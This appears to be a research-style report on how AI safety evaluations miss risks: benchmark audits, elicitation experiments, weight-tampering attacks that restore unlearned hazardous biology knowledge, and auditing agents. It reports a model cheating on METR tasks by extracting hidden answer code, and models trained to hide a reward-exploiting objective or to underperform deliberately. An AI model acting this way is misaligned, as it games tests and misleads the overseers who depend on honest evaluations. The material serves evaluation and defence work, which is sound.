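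However, the zeros apply only to six public benchmarks, not to everything developers test. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from specialists such as Apollo Research and METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own. They reply that confidential tests are not part of any standard system of public accountability. But their corpus also leaves out relevant tests they knew developers were using. OpenAI and Anthropic both used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and both used SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects. Including SecureBio's tests might have raised the CBRN count, and SWE-Bench is relevant to whether a model could help with AI research.

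Later system cards also report tests for some of the risks that the audited benchmarks don't cover. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded self-improvement evaluations, including SWE-Bench, for OpenAI's GPT-5. It also recorded tests of machine-learning research and deceptive alignment (in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims) for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that these popular benchmarks cannot by themselves show compliance with the code, but not the broader suggestion in *Bench-2-CoP* that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities.

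### Sorting 210 safety benchmarks

A corpus of general benchmarks makes safety testing look sparser than it is. In the review that supplied the earlier figures on pass rates and severity, Yu and colleagues looked only at safety benchmarks, defining safety broadly to include fairness, privacy and resistance to attack. They sorted 210 benchmarks using a risk-management matrix based on whether evaluators are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

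| | Risk understood | Risk not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators aware of it** | 170 | 33 |
| **Evaluators not aware of it** | 5 | 2 |

The 170 benchmarks test for predefined risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar kind of failure, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one succeeds. Five deal with problems that researchers have documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treat as safety concerns, such as the drop in performance when a model meets data unlike its training data. Two revealed behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One of these, LLMArena, put several agents together and found harmful patterns in their interactions, such as herding.

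These categories depend on the method of testing as well as the risk. For example, a fixed set of questions about an uncertain danger could count as testing a well-understood risk, and an automated search for new ways to draw out insults could count as exploring the unknown. The figure of 170 therefore shows that most benchmarks check for failures their builders had already specified. It does not show that those failures are minor, and the 81% does not measure how much of any set of risks the benchmarks cover.

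The reviewers' search method may also have raised the figure. They searched titles and abstracts for safety-related terms together with the word "benchmark". Most benchmarks are fixed sets of tests by design, so the search would often have missed reports of open-ended red-teaming. The reviewers then read papers in batches until new ones stopped adding new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of practice exist, but it does not produce a random sample for estimating proportions. Yu and colleagues themselves describe their exact counts as indicative trends.

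The same caution applies to two more of their counts, which help explain why long or interactive failures go unnoticed. They found that 68% of the benchmarks have the model respond only once, and 89% use fixed data. Only 34% explicitly state which risks they leave out. If more did, developers assembling a suite could spot many of its gaps from the benchmarks' documentation.

### Benchmarks for agents

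*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that test whether an agent behaves safely when it can take actions. Its timeline starts with two benchmarks in 2023 and shows the sharpest growth in 2025.

The audit compared the benchmarks with ten categories of risk. Some categories concern attacks or misuse, such as carrying out harmful tasks for a user or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Others concern the agent's own conduct, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal in ways its user would not accept. The list also includes damage to an agent's memory, leaks of private data and risks from interactions between agents.

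Li and colleagues found broad coverage across these categories. Nine of the 40 benchmarks address multi-agent safety, all in sandboxes (test environments isolated from real systems). But they warn that counting benchmarks often overstates how deeply a risk is tested. They also found that the field focuses more on dangers from outside the agent, such as hostile users, than on those that originate within it.

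The reviewers then checked whether different benchmarks rank models similarly for safety. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering harmful tasks, hidden instructions and misaligned goals. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmark rankings were no more similar than chance would predict.

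These benchmarks can disagree without any of them being faulty, because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at ignoring instructions hidden in an email. Twelve models are also too few to rule out a modest relationship between the scores. But the result gives developers no reason to assume that a model that scores well on one agent risk will be safe on another, so any risk that an audit finds untested needs its own test.

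### Why the audits give different pictures

Collusion and other multi-agent risks show how much the choice of corpus matters:

| Audit | Corpus | Basis for sorting | Tests of multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prandi and colleagues | 6 public benchmarks | 22 capabilities and propensities | 0 of 194,955 questions |
| Yu and colleagues | 210 safety benchmarks | Awareness and understanding of the risk | No separate category |
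| Li and colleagues | 40 agent-safety benchmarks | 10 categories of agent risk | 9 benchmarks |

The zero and the nine are consistent because the two corpora do not overlap. Li and colleagues exclude tests of a model's text output, such as BBQ, and tests that measure only capability. Those exclusions cover the kinds of test studied by Prandi and colleagues, who looked for benchmarks that large developers commonly reported. That criterion favours older and better-known tests, and many of the agent benchmarks were new or did not yet exist at the time of their search.

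In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) later grouped a different corpus, 19 public benchmarks, under the same four systemic risks. They found tests for each risk, including loss of control. This suggests that the earlier gap was largely in which benchmarks developers reported using, and less in which ones researchers had built. But Emmerson and colleagues chose benchmarks to fill the four categories, so their findings are not evidence that developers run these tests. They also caution that coverage remains uneven and that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

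Definitions also account for some of the difference. Emmerson and colleagues define harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A history question that a model gets wrong would not meet that definition, but it could count towards the manipulation total in *Bench-2-CoP*.

Even where a category has tests, the result can depend on how the questions are worded. Emmerson and colleagues reworded 1,188 test items in several ways and placed them in simulated working situations. Across 18 models, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100 when the researchers counted only the worst result for each item instead of the average. Part of that drop would occur even if the rewording had no consistent effect, because the lowest of several varying scores is below their average. In a blind check, a human rater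 also judged that 17% of the sampled changes had altered the harm under test. The drop therefore does not accurately measure how much the original questions missed.

### What developers publish

Auditors can also compare what developers report about their own suites with the requirements of a standard, such as the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The code requires evaluators to elicit propensities as well as capabilities. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming in it, so evaluators who follow the code must guard against this. They must also ensure that results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions.

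The Future of Life Institute compared the public reports of eight developers with the code's requirement on elicitation. Three developers described their methods. Anthropic reported that it let Claude Sonnet 4.5 use tools and make repeated attempts, revised prompts after studying the model's failures, and tested a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts on some of GPT-5's cybersecurity tests. It also used custom training and prompting, but its system card did not specify which evaluations used which technique.

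A result is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 72% with 12 attempts and over 99% with 50.

The institute recorded elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). They may have made some effort without reporting it, and the omission doesn't necessarily breach the code. Meta and major Chinese developers did not sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter, according to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European rules behind the code applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

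Companies may also publish test results from only before or only after they add safeguards to a model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined whether companies reported dangerous capabilities at both stages. Testing before safeguards are added shows what a model could do for someone who removed or bypassed them, while testing afterwards shows whether the safeguards work.

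They found that OpenAI had reported results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not for the versions with safeguards, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the safeguarded model. Among developers of open-weight models, Alibaba published basic tests with safeguards and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1. Meta said it had not detected meaningful help to malicious users from Llama 3.1, but gave few details. These findings concern models from 2024 and early 2025. By November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported using helpful-only versions of newer models.

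Bowen and colleagues illustrated the problem with four models. They measured knowledge of hazardous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly, so a report on refusals alone would have hidden how much more help o1 might give if someone got past its safeguards.

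Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their example has limits. They had no access to the models before safeguards were added, so they used the mild questions as a substitute. Their thresholds for separating high from low risk were arbitrary. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a formal safety evaluation.

The EU code partly requires both kinds of test. For assessing systemic risk, it defines a "model" to include its most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer that tested only its public version would usually miss some of what the definition covers.

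The public may still see only part of the evidence. Developers must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks. They have to publish only a summary, from which they may remove sensitive material, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An audit of public documents therefore measures disclosure, and a developer could do well or badly on it regardless of how good its private tests are.

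### Risks missing from the list

An audit can find missing tests only for the risks on its list. *Bench-2-CoP*, for example, lists 22 capabilities and propensities but has no separate entry for failures of an agent's memory, so a test suite could cover all 22 and still have no test for such failures. Li and colleagues do include an entry for them, and describe how one can happen without an attacker. When an agent has accumulated more text than it can process at once, its software may replace the earlier text with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may delete files or send messages without asking. Li and colleagues report that this has happened in real use.

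Comparing several lists helps because one group may have thought of a risk that another overlooked. Emmerson and colleagues started from the MIT Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, and connected each benchmark to a specific harm before assigning it to one of the EU's broad categories. This helps show when a category has tests for one kind of harm but not another. A longer list can still reflect its writers' assumptions, for instance that users will write in English.

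Finding risks that are on no list requires a different kind of test, such as open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without specifying it in advance. METR (2025) published an example safety framework, based on the EU code, that combines open-ended testing with planned evaluations.

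## Experiments that test the same model in different ways

To measure the elicitation gap, which is how much more a test could have drawn out of a model, researchers keep the model fixed, change one feature of the test and compare the scores. An audit of documents can find missing tests but can't measure this gap. Researchers have varied the harness, the computing budget, the use of further training, the scoring rule and the type of task. Some of these changes barely affect the score, while others raise it from middling to nearly perfect.

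### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win in as few actions as it can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports results with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

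The two harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The standard harness keeps only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

Astra's two best scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, so comparing them mixes two changes. At equal effort the results were:

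| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored higher than its best result with the standard harness. At maximum effort, the run also cost less with the Provider Adapter, about $17,300 compared with $26,100 with the standard harness.

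OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and produce. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

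ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The standard harness makes comparisons fair by treating every developer's model alike. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI argues for testing with those features because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use them. This argument is the stronger one for safety judgements because a test with the standard harness would understate what customers can already get from the model.

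Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and says TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake.

A harness can also supply skill that the model lacks. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) placed a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, in a harness for finding security flaws. The harness included pattern-matching code, a handwritten collection of exploits and a tool for detecting crashes. The full system found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a piece of software. Without the handcrafted parts, the same model found none that the researchers could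 confirm with a crash, though it cited the right line of code for two.

The score of nine out of nine measures the whole system fairly but is a poor measure of the model. The ARC-AGI-3 case differs because letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no knowledge of the games. Riegler and colleagues also cite a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks on which one model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. Both effects could contribute to a range that wide.

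### The computing budget

Evaluators usually stop a test once the agent has used a set number of tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of this limit with Irregular, which also runs cyber evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

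Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, of which the first adds 2.5 million tokens and the last full one adds 20 million. Large budgets are affordable for a single attempt, but evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

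AISI found the same pattern on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One required a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and performance showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

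The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon. The horizon is the length of task a model completes at a chosen success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates horizons for an 80% success rate on cyber tasks. For the best models tested, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

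AISI attributes much of this difference to the effect of token limits on long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an expert would take about 20 hours to complete its corporate network range, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

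Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the estimated growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Tests with the smaller budget therefore captured a shrinking share of what new models could do, and underestimated both their time horizons and how fast those were growing.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) extended AISI's work beyond cyber tasks. The researchers tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five attempts per task under each test condition. They used the same harness throughout, with compaction for long attempts. The table compares the largest budget evaluators typically use on each benchmark with the budget in the experiment.

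| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Experimental budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software projects | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
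| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI reports elsewhere that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The two findings are compatible because some published TerminalBench evaluations stop at around 930,000 tokens and others allow over 7 million. An evaluator using the smaller budget would miss a good deal of what the model can do with the larger one.

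The FrontierMath figure is the least certain of the five because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, so the usual limit does not appear to lower scores much there.

### Capabilities locked behind a password

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a small additional set of examples, sometimes brings out a skill when neither a better prompt nor a bigger budget does. If a model still fails after fine-tuning, it may have the skill and the method may be at fault. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this problem by hiding skills that they knew a model had. Unlike auditors searching for a planted behaviour, the evaluators here know which skill is hidden and try to unlock it.

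The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a strong model and a weak one. For programming, they used a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 1 billion.
2. They collect answers from both models to the same kinds of question.
3. They train the strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate the weak model otherwise.
4. They try to recover the strong answers without using the password.

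If x is a question, the training set contains pairs of two kinds:

(x, weak answer) and (password + x + password, strong answer).

The locked model's score with the password shows how much there is to recover. An elicitation method can then be judged by

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

A value of 0 means that the method recovered nothing, and a value of 1 means that it recovered the whole hidden skill.

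On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because each example carries less information. Demonstrations from one part of a subject also unlocked performance on other parts, and training could unlock skills that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

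Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from an older, weaker model outperformed that model but stayed below their own full ability, regardless of the number of examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, still recovered most of the skill if the model's initial attempts were good enough.

These results are encouraging for evaluators who can write good answers themselves, but less so for skills beyond those of any available human expert, where nobody can supply demonstrations and judging answers may also be hard. The locks were also artificial, and a skill hidden by ordinary training might be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues also had in mind future models that might deliberately underperform in safety tests. This kind of fine-tuning doesn't measure what a model could gain from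 tools or a better harness.

### Modifying a model's weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes could predict how much capability future prompts might bring out. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon.

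They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that searched for effective prompts and six that changed the model's weights or internal signals. The next table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the best version from each of four methods. The original model scored 70% on this test, and the last two columns use that score in the recovery formula instead of the score with a password.

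| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best internal attack | Recovered by prompts | Recovered by internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

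Representation rerouting was the most successful method by the researchers' own measure, and prompting alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples brought most of the knowledge back within 16 training steps. The last method in the table resisted this recovery much better, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a private attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of what unfamiliar prompts could achieve, but not a strict upper bound. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models descend from the same original, and most are successive versions from one of eight training runs.

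Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching a model something new, in which case the score is a poor measure of what the model already knew. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, prompting a model to imitate a professional translator brings out a skill it already has, while including a French–English dictionary in the prompt supplies the skill. The strongest attacks by Che and colleagues used biology papers, so they may have taught the model some biology. However, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step is unlikely to teach that much biology.

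For open-weight models the distinction matters less, since a malicious user can do the same training. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks on the weights, even though Meta was about to publish them. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many of these attacks, and the defences against them, in one toolkit. It measures both how harmful and how generally useful a model is after an attack, which helps show whether the attack produced a capable model or a broken one.

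### The scoring rule

Researchers can get very different results from a single set of attempts. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

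METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three rules is clearly right. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for exploiting bugs that may exist only in the test. Discarding the attempts would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but in this case discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon.

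METR considers none of the figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research. It based this safety judgement mostly on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

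Automated judges can cause errors in the opposite direction. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both older models, and used another language model to score the responses. The judge rated Claude's safeguards as broken in 40% of the attacks. One researcher then read all of those responses and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often treated neatly structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, the same manual check reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 46%.

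The figure of zero for Claude is not very reliable, because it comes from one reader who kept no record of individual decisions. Two automated graders applied a published scoring guide to every response and put Claude at 12% and 5%. Both are still far below the original judge's 40%, so that judge made Claude look much less safe than it was.

Scores also depend on which answer counts when a model can submit several. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and credited the best one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot recognise the good answer would get less from the model than the best-answer score suggests.

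### The type of task

The same change in elicitation can have a large effect on one kind of task and little on another. AISI finds that a larger computing budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. An agent giving medical advice can't check its work this way, which may explain why HealthBench scores barely moved with a larger budget.

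But allowing models to revise their answers on HealthBench raised the share of good responses by 14 points, and most of that gain came within three submissions. An evaluator who tried only larger budgets would have wrongly concluded that the usual test already showed the models' best performance.

The effect of feedback also varied by benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Splitting a budget into several short, separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment and can build on its earlier work.

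Even small details of a task can change the measured propensities of a model. METR believes the rate of cheating it observes depends partly on the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the instructions. A better harness or a larger budget cannot correct for a task that poorly represents real use, because evaluators would still be observing the model's behavior in the wrong situation.

### What academic papers disclose

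Readers can allow for these effects only if they know how the researchers ran a test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked whether academic papers provide that information. Their audit, first posted in May and revised in September, covers 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off. Among the papers on such models whose full text was available, only 21% disclosed which setting the researchers used, and 2% of abstracts did. Of all the available full texts, 18% stated when the test took place. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested.

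The papers also tended to test models that were behind the best available. On a capability index where GPT-5 scores 150, the median paper's best model was about 10 points behind the leading public model at the time of the test, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For many papers, the audit had to estimate the test date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Those papers may be more careful than most, but the difference is a reason to treat the 10-point figure with caution.

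Gringras and Salahshoor also show how several modest shortfalls could combine. If a test has nine shortfalls that each reduce measured performance by 10%, and the effects multiply, measured performance is 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what the model can do. They acknowledge that the effects interact in practice and strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, so this is an illustration and not an estimate.

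A language model extracted the information from the papers, and the audit did not repeat any of the tests. A model may have been elicited well even if the paper omits the settings. Most of the papers were also not safety evaluations, so the percentages are weak evidence about developers' own suites. They are relevant to officials and journalists who rely on academic studies to judge what AI can do. These readers would usually not be told that the model was old or weakly tested.

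### Publishing scores as lower bounds

AISI proposes that evaluators stop treating capability as a single number. If a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, AISI regards that score as a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of score against tokens, with details of the test, so that readers could see whether the model had reached its limit or the test had stopped too early.

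They measure the remaining growth by comparing the score at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

growth = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counts as level if a tenfold increase in the token budget would add less than one percentage point to the score, assuming the recent rate of gain continued. On AISI's collection of 71 cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual budget. A level curve shows only that more tokens add little with that harness, and a different method might still raise the score.

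A score is a valid lower bound on capability only if the successes are genuine and were achieved by the model or system being assessed. METR's estimate of more than 270 hours is not a valid lower bound because it counts cheating as success. The flaw-finding system's score of nine out of nine is not a valid lower bound for the small model because the whole system achieved it. Sampling error can also push a score above the true value, especially with only a dozen tasks.

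Even a valid lower bound on a model's success rate may not be enough to make a safety decision. If a developer's threshold is 20% and the test shows a success rate of at least 5%, the model could be above or below the threshold. AISI gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Publishing the curve of success rate against token budget would at least show the developer that 5% was not the model's limit.

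Low token budgets are still useful for comparing models under identical conditions. AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one series of time-horizon estimates because, without it, the latest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that, because of the limit and its simple harness, the estimates understate what the models can do. This makes them a poor basis for deciding whether any of the models is safe.

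Critics could object that unlimited elicitation measures performance that no real user could achieve. Someone asking for medical advice cannot check 999 attempts against an answer key, and most users cannot retrain a model. By this reasoning, a developer that tests under such conditions may impose safeguards against a danger that hardly anyone could cause.

The strength of the objection depends on the threat. Feedback is realistic in hacking, because an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for someone trying to make a pathogen, who may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether the instructions were right. Retraining is realistic when a developer publishes the weights or a thief obtains them. For other models, Che and colleagues defend retraining as a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings for several times the load they expect.

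The objection is weaker when it rests on cost. AISI's 50-million-token tests cost around $10 a run, which ordinary users can afford, and falling prices will make larger token budgets affordable too. More elaborate elicitation is also not always less realistic. On ARC-AGI-3, the settings that gave higher scores cost less and were close to those in products already on sale.

McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could do, while results at high budgets indicate what a wealthy organisation or a state could do, which is a reason to report both. This fits the EU code's requirement that elicitation match the abilities of likely misusers. A developer would have to say which misusers it has in mind and choose the budget, tools and training to match. Those choices are harder to defend for a model that anyone can download and modify.

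## Searching for what the suite missed: targeted probing and red-teaming

Better elicitation helps only when evaluators know which property to look for. To find a property nobody has listed, or one that appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test, evaluators need to search, with each attempt building on the last. Red-teamers have long done this by hand, and developers now also use auditing agents, AI systems that design and run probes of another model.

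### How an adaptive search works

A fixed suite tests every model on the same questions, regardless of its answers. This makes scores comparable, but it is an inefficient way to find a failure that requires several conditions at once. Suppose a failure occurs only with one kind of user, one kind of task and one kind of tool, and there are ten kinds of each. Only one of the 1,000 combinations triggers the failure, so a suite that tests 50 combinations at random has a 5% chance of including it. If the model behaves slightly oddly whenever even one of the three conditions is met, a searcher who chooses each test based on earlier results can identify the conditions one at a time in at most 30 attempts. If the model behaves normally until all three are met, this approach is no better than guessing.

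Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a search that began with such a hint. They had trained a model to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. Their auditing agent did not know this. With its search as the example, the full loop looks like this:

1. **Form a hypothesis.** The agent had a tool that made the model write messages from imagined users. Some of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested that a user's employer might matter.
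2. **Build a scenario.** The agent wrote to the model as users from different AI companies.
3. **Observe.** The model favoured the users from Anthropic.
4. **Revise.** If the replies had not differed, the agent could have dropped the idea or tried a narrower one, such as a particular job or kind of request.
5. **Confirm.** A careful auditor would repeat the comparison with everything except the employer held constant.
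6. **Make a repeatable test.** A developer could then store a set of draft research papers, submit each one under several employers' names, and run the same comparison on every later model.

An agent that could only chat with the model rarely found the favouritism. With the extra tool, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Models with planted behaviours

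Nobody can tell what share of an ordinary model's failures a search has found, because the total is unknown. To address this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) established the format for auditing games, in which researchers try to find a problem deliberately planted in a model. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. In another auditing game, auditors who could see only the models' outputs could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

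People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with three kinds of agent built at Anthropic.

| Agent | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, working alone | Find the hidden objective in the game by Marks and colleagues | 13% of runs |
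| Many investigators, with findings pooled | The same | 42% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Find ten planted behaviours by holding many conversations in parallel | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test that separates models with a given behaviour from those without it | 88% of runs |

Pooling helped because a single investigator tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. But if each run had an independent 13% chance of success, and the pooling step always kept a correct answer, four runs would have been enough to reach 43%. Pooling many agents reached only 42%, which suggests that the runs tended to miss the same things or that the pooling step discarded correct answers. Even these rates may be too high, since the researchers developed the investigator on the same game they used to measure it.

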